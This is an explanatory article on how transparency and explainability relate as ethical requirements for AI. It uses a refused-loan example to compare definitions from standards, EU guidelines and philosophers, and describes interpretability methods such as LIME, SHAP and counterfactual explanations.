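# Explainability and Transparency as Ethical Requirements for AI: How the Two Are Related

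## What the two words mean and why their relation is disputed

Transparency and explainability are two requirements that ethics guidelines, technical standards and laws place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Roughly, transparency concerns the information people have about a system, and explainability concerns whether anyone can tell them, in terms they understand, how it works or why it produced a particular result. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a survey of 84 AI ethics guidelines from around the world in which transparency was the most common principle.

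Writers agree far less on what the words mean. Some use them as synonyms, others treat one as a component of the other, and a few think they refer to quite different duties. Two people who both demand "transparency" from a bank may therefore want different things from it.

### A refused loan

Take a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 who asks her bank for a loan. The bank scores applicants by a simple rule, invented for illustration:

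score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of dollars + balance in thousands of dollars

The bank lends to anyone who scores 24 or more. She scores 2 × 5 + 4 = 14, so it refuses her. With the rule in front of her, she can check the arithmetic and see that her age played no part. She can also work out that she would have qualified with a balance of $14,000 at the same income, or an income of $100,000 at the same balance.

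Now suppose the bank replaces the rule with a large neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using records of past loans. The bank enters the applicant's income, her balance and several hundred other facts about her, and the network outputs a refusal. The bank probably bought the network from a software company. Under the European Union's AI Act, that company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is an affected person.

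If the bank published all the network's weights, the applicant would have the whole network, just as she had the whole rule, but she still would not know why the bank turned her down. Whether the bank would have been transparent with her depends on which of two senses of "transparent" we use.

### Two senses of transparency

In the disclosure sense, a system is transparent when information about it is open to inspection, whether or not the reader can make sense of it. The information may be code, data, documents, or the fact that the bank uses such a system. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a standard from two international standards bodies, comes close to this sense when it describes transparency as the property "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". The drafters clearly hope the information will help people understand the system, but their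 definition requires only that people receive it.

In the understanding sense, a system is transparent to a given audience when that audience has information about the system that it can understand and use for a given purpose. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) gives a very demanding version, in which the system's internal mechanisms must be accessible and understandable "to humans without technical background", a test that a file of several million weights fails. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) emphasizes use more, and considers transparency meaningful when it connects to a person's own life and supports the possibility of acting.

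Larsson and Heintz point to an old metaphor, "knowing is seeing", to explain why people slide so easily from one sense to the other. The same metaphor lies behind talk of black boxes and of being in the dark. It suits the scoring rule, because anyone who sees the rule understands it, but it misleads about the network, because a person can look at all of it and learn almost nothing.

In a third use of the word, almost opposite to these, engineers and some philosophers call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it, as a practised driver stops noticing the steering wheel. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, contrast this "seeing through" a device with "seeing into" it. A loan app so smooth that the applicant never thinks about the scoring behind it would be transparent in this third sense but opaque in the others. The ethical dispute is about seeing into systems,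 so the third use can be set aside.

### Explainability, interpretability and black boxes

Explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to give understandable reasons for how it works or why it produced an output. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) similarly defines it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The audience matters because an engineer at the software company might understand an account of the network that the applicant, and perhaps the loan officer too, would not.

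The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. A March 2025 draft of the same specification, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which identifies sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not the system relied on them. Under the draft, an explanation may express either one. A letter that attributes a refusal to the applicant's low balance could therefore count as an explanation even if the network had reacted to something else, provided that a low balance was sufficient grounds for refusal. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually did, and the draft's definition of an explanation does not guarantee it.

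Most technical writers use "interpretability" to mean the degree to which a person can follow a model's workings directly. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* gives two tests from the literature. Under the first, a model is fully interpretable if a human can understand the full set of causes of a given output. Under the second, it is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. The scoring rule passes both tests, so it is inherently interpretable, and the rule itself serves as the explanation. For the network, the bank would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training or after the decision.

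A black-box model is one whose working is hidden or too complex for a person to follow. The ISO/IEC draft gives these two cases separate names. A "closed box" is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs. An "opaque box" is a system that does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, which a note in the draft says is usually true of a structure of millions of parameters. A simple scoring rule that a bank keeps secret is therefore a closed box, even though anyone who saw the rule could understand it. If the bank instead used a neural network and published it, the system would be opaque but not closed.

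Not everyone uses the words this way. Mittelstadt warns that broadly agreed definitions do not yet exist, and ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. One reason is that lawmakers and engineers have different vocabularies. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) lists the words each group favours, and "transparency" is on both lists, while "explainability" is only on the technologists'.

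Even careful readers confuse the terms. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) wrote that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's scheme puts explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. They have since corrected this in footnotes. Lipton's heading was interpretability, and he placed transparency and post hoc explanation under it. They also conceded that a definition they had quoted for explainability was originally a definition of interpretability. The mistake changes the meaning, because in Lipton's scheme a model can lack transparency and still be open to explanation after the fact.

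### Where opacity comes from

Opacity, the lack of transparency, has several sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources, and later writers have relied on her division.

One is secrecy, where the bank, or the company that sold it the network, does not want outsiders to look. According to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the usual excuses are that the model is a trade secret and that applicants who knew how it worked would game it. They accept that both worries are sometimes genuine, but argue that decision-makers have reasons of their own to exaggerate them, since secrecy can hide bias and bad design.

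Burrell's next source of opacity is the audience's lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read program code, so many applicants who could follow the scoring rule in a sentence of English would not understand it as a few lines of software. Disclosure alone does not help them much, but education would, and so would an expert who reads the code for them.

Machine learning at scale is also complex, and neither publication nor education removes that complexity. The network's weights do not correspond one by one to considerations such as "low balance", so a fluent programmer who reads them all will not find a reason for the refusal. The program that trained the network is shorter and more readable, but reading it does not explain the refusal either. Larsson and Heintz note that harmful bias tends to arise from the relation between data and algorithm during training, and that a review of the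 code is very unlikely to reveal it.

Cofone and Strandburg think commentators overstate the importance of this last kind of opacity. Nobody may be able to say why the network refused this applicant, but the bank can still disclose what data went into training, the main design choices, and how often the network errs for different groups of applicants. That seems right, and it undermines any bank's claim that complexity justifies publishing nothing. However, these disclosures would not tell the applicant why she was refused.

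Complexity also creates two kinds of opacity, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity is the failure to understand what a trained network has learned from the world and why it gives the outputs it does, such as why a particular applicant's figures led to a refusal. Learning opacity is the failure to understand how training produced that network. Training starts with initial weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on past loans. Each adjustment affects the next, and small differences in the starting weights or the data can lead to a markedly different network. Stein and Raidl argue that these features are fundamental to how networks learn, and that some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible.

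Learning opacity illustrates the dispute over words unusually clearly. The designers have full access to the training process and can record every weight at every step. They may still not understand why training went as it did, even though they don't lack skill. The process is entirely transparent to them if transparency means disclosure, but not if it means understanding.

### The question and the answers to it

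The question is whether a system that is not explainable is therefore not transparent. If so, every transparent system must be explainable, and the bank cannot make its network transparent just by publishing it. It would not follow that every explainable system is transparent, so anyone who claims that good reasons in a letter make up for a secret model needs a further argument.

In the disclosure sense the entailment fails, and the published network is the counterexample. In the understanding sense it looks as though it must hold, but even there the purpose makes a difference. An auditor who wants to know whether the software company tested the network on applicants of all ages can obtain the test records, understand them and act on them, although nobody can explain a single refusal. Picking a sense therefore settles less than one might hope. People also disagree about which sense an ethical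 duty of transparency ought to have, and about what explanations are for. Four answers dominate:

- Explainability is part of transparency, as *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* and the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines have it, so a system that nobody can explain falls short of transparency however much its owner publishes.
- Transparency is one route to explainability, roughly as in Lipton's scheme, and post hoc explanation is another route for models that nobody can follow directly.
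- The two are separate requirements, since for Mittelstadt questions about how a model works belong to interpretability, and questions about how people designed, tested and govern it belong to transparency.
- The two are rivals in practice, because a company that hands out explanations can use them to put off demands for disclosure.

Another view is that both requirements matter only as means to something else, such as justifying a decision or allowing people to challenge it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) comes close to this view. It calls transparency "widely required but poorly defined" and proposes that a system is transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer the questions that person's role entitles them to ask. An applicant and a regulator have different questions, so the same system might be transparent to one and not the other.

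The bank's obligations depend on which answer is correct. Suppose it publishes the network's code and weights and sends the applicant nothing else. If explainability is part of transparency, the bank has left part of its duty unmet. On the route view, publication would have been enough for the old scoring rule, which people can follow, but it does not make the network understandable, so the bank must try a post hoc explanation. On Mittelstadt's division, the bank would still owe the public most of what he calls transparency, because weights do not record how the company built and tested the network or who answers for it. Those who fear that explanations crowd out disclosure would be the most satisfied, since outsiders can now test the network themselves.

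Suppose instead that the bank keeps the network secret and sends a letter saying, "We refused your application because your balance was too low." On the route view, an accurate letter may be all that explainability requires. If explainability is only a part of transparency, the letter satisfies that part but not the rest. Critics who see the two as rivals will suspect that the bank sent the letter to avoid showing anyone the model.

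For those who care about people being able to challenge decisions, whether the letter or the published weights are more useful depends on what has gone wrong. If the bank has recorded a balance of $4,000 for an applicant who has $14,000, she can catch the mistake from the letter, but almost certainly not from the weights. If the network refuses women more often than men with the same finances, she can't tell from her letter, because the pattern appears only across many applicants. An auditor with access to the network could find it quickly.

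## The view that explainability is part of transparency

People usually want transparency for the sake of something else. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed the 84 ethics guidelines mentioned earlier and found that their writers mostly present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some also expect it to build trust, serve legal needs or support democracy. Most of these benefits depend on somebody understanding the information. The refused applicant cannot make sense of the network's published weights, so they give her no grounds for trusting the bank. If those benefits are why transparency matters, a bank that publishes the weights and explains nothing has not served the purpose of transparency, and it is natural to conclude that it has not been transparent with her.

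The claim that explainability is part of transparency can mean two things. It can mean that explainability is a component of transparency, so a system that nobody can explain is not transparent, or at least not fully. It can also mean that explainability is one kind of transparency among several, so the same system lacks that kind but may have others. Supporters of the view do not always make clear which they mean.

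### The European expert group's guidelines

The best-known version of the view is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which lists transparency as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and divides it into traceability, explainability and communication. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote the guidelines, which are not binding.

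Traceability means keeping records. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) quotes the experts as asking for the data sets, the labelling of the data and the algorithms to be documented "to the best possible standard", along with the system's decisions. An investigator can then check these records when something goes wrong. Explainability, in the Commission's summary, means explaining systems and their decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do.

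The bank could do well on two of these and fail the third. Suppose it keeps complete records of how the software company trained the network, tells the applicant that a network scored her, and tells her how often the network makes mistakes. If nobody can explain why the network refused her, the bank still has not met the transparency requirement, because explainability is one of the requirement's components. But because the bank has done well on the other two, "not fully transparent" would describe it more fairly than "not transparent".

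The experts' terms do not fit this division neatly. As Walmsley notes, "explicability" is also one of the four ethical principles behind the guidelines. He places under it the experts' request for explanations of a system's design choices and of the rationale for deploying it, which they call "business model transparency". An account of why the bank bought the network would therefore count as both an explanation and transparency. The experts thus also used the words the other way round, which complicates citing the guidelines as proof that explainability falls under transparency. The preamble to the EU's AI Act recalls the guidelines and still includes explainability in its description of transparency.

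### What the reviews of guidelines counted

Reviewers of ethics guidelines have also tended to group explainability with transparency. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents they reviewed, compared with 68 for justice and fairness. They counted eight labels as transparency: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing".

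Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles, including "transparency/explainability/auditability". Under this principle, the development and use of AI should be transparent to interested parties, and the information should be understandable to non-experts and open to audit when necessary. Most of the documents valued transparency, according to *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, Lab Manager's news summary of the review. Corrêa and colleagues also report figures from two smaller reviews. Fjeld and colleagues, who used the joint heading "transparency/explainability", found it in 94% of 36 documents, while Hagendorff found transparency in 68% of his sample.

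These numbers show wide support for some requirement in this area, and they show that several teams of readers grouped the words together, but they don't show that explainability is part of transparency. Jobin's count of 73 documents would include one that asked only for companies to publish their source code and one that asked only for explanations in plain language, so the total doesn't show how many called for explanations. The grouping would also look the same if the words were synonyms or named separate duties that happen to come up in the same paragraph.

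The reviews are also not fully independent of one another. Corrêa's team began with a list of principles from earlier reviews, which already combined transparency and explainability into one entry and listed auditability separately. The team later merged similar entries. A merged principle had to appear more than ten times, and it had to be one that could not fit into another category without being redefined. This is a sensible rule for sorting 200 documents, but it does not establish how the concepts are related.

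Jobin and colleagues are cautious about the agreement they found. The guidelines differ greatly over what developers should disclose, from source code to a system's limitations to investments in AI, and they also differ over how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organizations mainly propose audits, while companies make most of the proposals for technical solutions. A bank and a regulator could therefore both endorse transparency but have quite different work in mind.

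Hooper and Lunn (2024) still use the same scheme in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, which compares guidelines from ten countries that lead in AI research and development. They call transparency an umbrella term that includes explainability. They found that the guidelines discuss explainability more often than transparency, and they attribute this to transparency being the umbrella term. That may be right, since people often use a specific word more than the general one that covers it, as with "dog" and "mammal". But the guidelines could also discuss explainability more often if the two were separate and the drafters cared more about explanations. The evidence is also thin, since the review covers one document per country, each with between 73 and 601 words on the subject.

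Hooper and Lunn mention an earlier study by Balasubramaniam and colleagues, who examined 16 organizations' guidelines and found it hard to distinguish transparency from explainability. This suggests that many people who draft guidelines have not settled on a relation between the two. We need an argument about the concepts to decide whether explainability is part of transparency, and philosophers have offered some.

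### Outward and functional transparency

Walmsley, a philosopher at University College Cork, sorts transparency by what the information is about. "Outward" transparency concerns the relation between a system and the people around it, such as its developers, users and the media, while "functional" transparency concerns the system's inner workings. He divides outward transparency into three types and functional transparency into two.

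| Kind | What it concerns | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Outward, about values | The aims and values behind the system | The bank says whether it bought the network to cut losses or to lend to more people |
| Outward, descriptive | An honest account of what the system can and cannot do | The bank does not exaggerate the network's accuracy |
| Outward, user-facing | Whether people know they are dealing with AI | The applicant learns that a network scored her |
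| Functional, type | How the system works in general | How much a balance counts compared with an income |
| Functional, token | Why the system gave a particular output | Why the network refused this applicant |

Explainability belongs to the functional half of transparency. Walmsley illustrates it with COMPAS, a commercial program that uses the answers to 137 questions to score offenders' risk of reoffending. Courts in several US states have used these scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Explaining how the answers produced a particular prisoner's risk score of 80% would provide token transparency, while explaining how the program weighs housing against education in general would provide type transparency.

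A general account of how a system makes decisions is often enough to explain a particular one. Anyone who knows the bank's old scoring rule and the applicant's figures can work out why the bank refused her. One can also explain a single decision without a general account, for example by noting that a prisoner scored especially high on a few key measures. But Walmsley points out that unfairness is harder to confirm in a single decision than in a general pattern, because someone can usually defend any one refusal with a plausible argument.

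If nobody can explain a system, it lacks functional transparency almost by definition. It may still have every kind of outward transparency, which according to Walmsley requires little more than honesty. He thinks functional transparency is often difficult or impossible to achieve with machine learning, and sometimes undesirable. People who know how a system works can cheat it, as when job applicants add the word "Oxford" to a CV in invisible white text to get past a screening program. In addition, machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns nobody knew to look for, so requiring people to understand every pattern could remove the reason for using it. Where functional transparency is not achievable, he tentatively suggests settling for a way to challenge decisions.

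Walmsley's taxonomy therefore supports a weaker claim than the European guidelines do. Explainability is one kind of transparency, and a bank without it can be transparent in other ways. But the taxonomy also suggests that this should not reassure the applicant much, because outward transparency is the easier half to provide, and a bank that wants to call itself transparent will be tempted to provide only that.

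### Transparent to whom, and for what

A stronger version of the view holds that transparency requires understanding. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about something is available and accessible to an audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. They call this moral transparency when the purpose is to give an account of how the thing supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

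Each condition can fail separately. Information is available if it exists, so this condition fails if the bank never recorded what data it fed into the network. Information is accessible if the audience can get it, which rules out a secret scoring rule and a crucial fact in a footnote that nobody could be expected to find. It is understandable if the audience can grasp how the pieces fit together. Hayes and colleagues apply this condition in two ways, since an expert may grasp something that the applicant cannot. Information is relevant if it answers the audience's question in an amount and form they can use.

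They argue that transparency is not the same as openness, because openness is an attitude and an algorithm cannot be forthright. Information can also become public against an organization's will. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programs, the public knew more about the agency, although it had not been open. Both points are correct, but they show only that transparency does not require willingness to disclose. Someone who uses "transparency" in the disclosure sense can accept them, because a leaked file is open to inspection too.

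Their other argument bears more directly on explainability. An organization can release a great deal of information and still leave everyone confused, and they think it "seems unreasonable to say that something which is esoteric is transparent". They see explanation as how understandable information reaches an audience, and they call it "a relevant feature of transparency".

### The argument from understanding

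Hayes and colleagues apply their definition to a loan. The applicant, or an advocate acting for her, is the audience. She asks for the reason behind a credit-scoring tool's decision, and her purpose is to contest it. Their definition allows us to set out an argument from her failure to understand the decision to the system's lack of transparency:

1. A system is transparent to an audience for a purpose only if the audience can obtain information about it that the audience can understand and that is sufficient for the purpose.
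2. The applicant wants to contest the reason for her refusal, and information is sufficient for that only if it lets her understand why the network refused her.
3. Nothing she can obtain lets her understand why the network refused her.
4. So she cannot obtain information that is sufficient for her purpose.
5. So the network is not transparent to her for that purpose.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true. If the bank uses its old scoring rule and publishes it, the third premise is false, because she can see how the rule produced her score and argue that it gives income too much weight. If the bank uses the network and publishes the weights, the third premise is true, and the lack of explainability leads to a lack of transparency. The information is available and accessible, but she cannot understand it, and hiring an expert will not help if nobody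 can explain the refusal.

The third premise concerns what she could understand, whether or not she does. If the bank sends her a clear and accurate explanation and she throws it away unread, the system is still transparent to her. The premise can become false without any change to the network. Suppose the bank runs altered copies of her application through the network and finds that it would have accepted her with a balance of $15,000. Once the bank tells her so, she knows how much to save, and for that purpose the system has become more transparent. She still doesn't know why the network gives so much weight to balances, so she may not know enough to argue that the reason was unfair.

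The second premise is easier to doubt. It holds when she objects to the bank's reasons, but she can object to a factual error, such as a wrongly recorded balance, without understanding the network.

It also fails for some other audiences. Hayes and colleagues imagine a civil society organization that asks a lender to show that its credit-scoring algorithm is fair. The lender might respond with details of the training data and a comparison of scores across groups. That could expose a good deal of discrimination even if nobody could explain an individual score.

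They accept the consequence that explainability is not absolutely necessary and may be required only as far as it helps people check that a system respects their values. In their view, a company need not design a transparent algorithm if someone can demonstrate that the algorithm will cause no harm where the company uses it, although they think this condition counts against using opaque algorithms when the risks are high. So even the definition that makes the best case for the view does not support the claim that every unexplainable system is non-transparent. It supports only the claim that such a system is not transparent to people who need to know why it decided as it did, such as an applicant who thinks the bank refused her for a bad reason.

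Anyone who uses "transparency" in the disclosure sense will reject the argument's first premise. They can consistently say that the published network is transparent but very hard to understand, just as a law printed only in Latin is public even where nobody reads Latin. Yet few people would praise a government for its transparency if it printed all its laws in Latin, and the reason seems to be that citizens need to know what the laws require of them. The applicant is in a similar position, so when the duty is owed to her, the understanding sense fits its purpose better. The disclosure sense is more defensible when the duty is owed to the public at large, because outsiders can run tests on a published network without understanding how it works.

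### Whether the word then covers too much

A critic might object that "transparency" now covers nearly everything. Hayes and colleagues want information about a tool's goals, training data and code, the appeal procedures of the organization that uses it, and even the supplier's country and the diversity of its workforce. Walmsley adds honest publicity. If all of this is transparency, a bank that "lacks transparency" could have hidden its scoring rule, exaggerated the accuracy of its network, or bought a network that nobody can explain. These faults need different remedies, and the critic would prefer different names for them.

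The word "safe" is just as broad, yet people use it without difficulty. A ladder is safe for a person of a certain weight doing a certain job, and nobody needs to decide whether it is safe in general. Similarly, we can say specifically that the network is not transparent to the applicant for the purpose of contesting the reason for her refusal. The same network may, without contradiction, be transparent to an auditor with a different purpose. The separate conditions also help identify the fault, since a secret scoring rule fails the access condition and a published network fails the understanding condition.

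This answers the critic as long as people specify the audience and the purpose, but many do not. A guideline that only calls for AI systems to be transparent leaves both open, so a bank can choose an audience it already satisfies. Hayes and colleagues offer some guidance. They hold that the duty falls on those with a relevant responsibility for the system, and that the people to whom they owe it depend on the relations between them. But they also allow a bank to restrict disclosure where, for instance, full disclosure would reveal personal data. The bank may then give the details only to a reliable auditor with sufficient powers of enforcement, provided that it documents and justifies the restriction. The auditor could therefore understand the network well enough to approve it while the applicant still has no idea why it rejected her application.

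## The view that transparency is one way to make a system explainable

Researchers in explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops ways to explain models, usually put the two requirements in the opposite order. They want people to understand a model, and they treat transparency as one way to achieve this. If the bank's network is too complex for anyone to follow, the bank can't rely on transparency, but it can still try to explain the refusal in other ways.

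### Lipton's two routes

Much of this ordering goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the ways of interpreting a model into two groups. The first, transparency, means understanding how the model works. The second, post hoc explanation, extracts other useful information from a trained model, often without revealing how it works. Lipton called the overall goal interpretability, but many later writers call it explainability.

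His "transparency" is a version of the understanding sense, and it applies only to the model. It does not matter here whether the bank tells applicants that it uses a network or keeps records of the training. Lipton distinguishes three levels:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as the applicant did with the scoring rule.
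- Decomposability concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the scoring rule, the 2 means that $10,000 of income counts for as much as $2,000 of balance.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that the training of a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A lack of this kind of transparency is roughly what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

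A model can have one of these without the others. Nobody could work through a linear model with 5,000 inputs by hand, even though its training is well understood. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a small neural network. He adds that linear models often need elaborate, engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, and those inputs may mean nothing to an outsider. Even a simple coefficient can mislead, as in a model of flu risk where vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

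Lipton's examples of post hoc explanation include sentences in plain language, pictures of what a network has learned, and similar past cases. He points out that people also explain themselves post hoc. A loan officer can say why she refused someone even though nobody can inspect the workings of her brain, and her explanation may come from a different process than her decision did. If we accept her explanations, it seems inconsistent to deny that anyone can explain an opaque model.

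Lipton recognizes that the comparison also gives a reason for caution. Admissions officers have cited applicants' "leadership" or "originality" to justify decisions that were racially or sexually discriminatory. An engineer who tunes explanations until they satisfy people might, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are just as plausible and misleading.

### A passive property and an activity

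In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 contributions to the field and used "explainability" as the name for the goal. They describe interpretability, which they say is also called transparency, as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. They describe explainability as active, covering any procedure meant to clarify how the model functions. They consider it the broader concept and define it relative to an audience.

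The scoring rule has the passive property from the day the bank adopts it, whether or not any applicant asks to see it. The network lacks this property, and although an engineer can explain something by running a procedure to find out which inputs led to the refusal, the network remains as hard to follow as before.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues keep Lipton's three levels but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This doesn't work on Lipton's definitions, because a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. A person could work through a neural network with a handful of weights by hand, but nobody could guarantee in advance where its training would end up. The nesting works better on their own definition of algorithmic transparency, the ability to follow how a model gets from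 an input to an output, although they illustrate that definition with Lipton's point about training.

Later writers have kept the new definition. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that the user be able to inspect the model through mathematical analysis, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires the mathematical process from input to output to be "fully open". The bank's network would arguably pass once the bank published it, because people could then check every multiplication. Yet Lipton introduced this level partly to describe what neural networks lack. In ten years, its definition has moved most of the way from the understanding sense of transparency to the disclosure sense.

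### What recent surveys keep and what they change

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 still distinguish models that people can follow directly from models that need a separate explanation. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) applies this distinction by recommending that engineers use post hoc methods when a model is not transparent enough for the application. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, includes the distinction in the definitions, using interpretability in its usual technical sense and explainability for insight from outside the model "without necessarily revealing internal mechanisms".

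The terminology is much less consistent. According to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), researchers often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) knowingly use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. They also first present transparent models as an alternative to explaining opaque ones, then list transparency among the benefits of explainable AI.

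Two works from February 2026 use "explainable" in nearly opposite ways. In the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), explainable AI explains a black box with a second, approximate model or with scores for its variables, while interpretable AI is a transparent "glass-box" model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates introspective explanations, which report the actual decision process, from post hoc rationalization, and notes that people often call models that give introspective explanations "explainable" or "transparent". The bank's scoring rule would therefore be explainable in the second work's vocabulary but only interpretable in the first's.

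In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) offer 15 definitions that aim to remove such ambiguities. They link interpretability to how a model made a decision and explainability to why it did. They also hope to promote transparency, but the 15 definitions do not include it.

Some authors attribute to Lipton a view he did not hold. Kieser and colleagues corrected their claim that he put explainability at the top of his scheme, but their chapter still presents transparency as the disclosure of a system's technical properties. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of AI for analysing tissue images, likewise define transparency by whether developers disclose enough for others to scrutinize and govern the system, and they cite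 Lipton for treating it at that level. Their definition is reasonable, but it differs from Lipton's. A bank that published its network with full documentation would meet their standard without meeting his.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature on interpretability and explainability. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, others that an explainable model is automatically interpretable, and the rest use the words interchangeably. Zhong proposes that interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. Including communication in the definition is useful because an applicant gets no explanation from the bank's scoring rule unless someone communicates it to them.

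### How to explain the refusal

The simplest way to explain a refusal is to use an inherently interpretable model. The bank's rule is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the balance is above $10,000, and anyone can trace the path that led to the refusal. Mumuni and Mumuni also describe generalized additive models, which have the form

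score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(balance) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to the data during training, so the bank could let the first $5,000 of a balance count for more than the next $5,000. People could still read each input's effect off its own graph.

For the network, the bank needs a post hoc method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case. Adapted to the loan, it works roughly as follows:

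1. The bank makes several thousand altered copies of the application, changing some of the entries in each.
2. It runs every copy through the network and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the real application.
4. It fits a linear rule with only a few inputs to the results, so that errors on the closest copies matter most.
5. It reports the rule's coefficients as the explanation.

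In step 4 the bank looks for the simple rule g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f(z) is the network's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple rule's output, and π(z) is the weight. If the bank did this with the scores from its old rule, it would get back the coefficients 2 and 1, because that rule is the same linear formula everywhere. The network's behaviour varies across applications, so the coefficients fitted to it describe it only near this application. If its behaviour varies sharply even there, no linear rule will fit well, but the bank can measure and report the fit.

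Ribeiro and colleagues applied one such method, LIME, to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME used only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and it showed that in one case the classifier was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

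Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a method of feature attribution, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average output over all applicants, then adds the facts about this applicant one at a time and records how much each fact changes the expected output. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

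For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and each input's share is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the bank's applicants have an average income of $70,000 and an average balance of $12,000, the average score is 2 × 7 + 12 = 26.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in tens of thousands | 5 | 7 | 2 × (5 − 7) = −4 |
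| Balance, in thousands | 4 | 12 | 1 × (4 − 12) = −8 |

The shares add up to −12, and 26 − 12 = 14, which is her score. Compared with the average applicant, she lost twice as many points for her balance as for her income.

The order can matter if the bank attributes the decision instead of the score, writing 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. For simplicity, let one applicant with average figures stand in for all the others. That applicant scores 26 and gets the loan. If we lower the income to $50,000 first, the score falls to 22 and the bank refuses. Lowering the balance afterwards doesn't change the decision, so income gets −1 and balance gets 0. If we lower the balance to $4,000 first, the score falls to 18 and the bank also refuses, so balance gets −1 and income gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives each input −½. Income and balance now have equal attributions, although the rule and the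 applicant haven't changed.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the output meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's actual output. An input that is missing must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. The exact calculation is rarely practical, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. With several hundred inputs, the bank would have to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

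*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been different if those values had been different and everything else the same. Such an explanation does not divide up the output. The applicant already had two from the old rule, one with a balance of $14,000 and the other with an income of $100,000. Another could change both, for instance to an income of $70,000 and a balance of $10,000.

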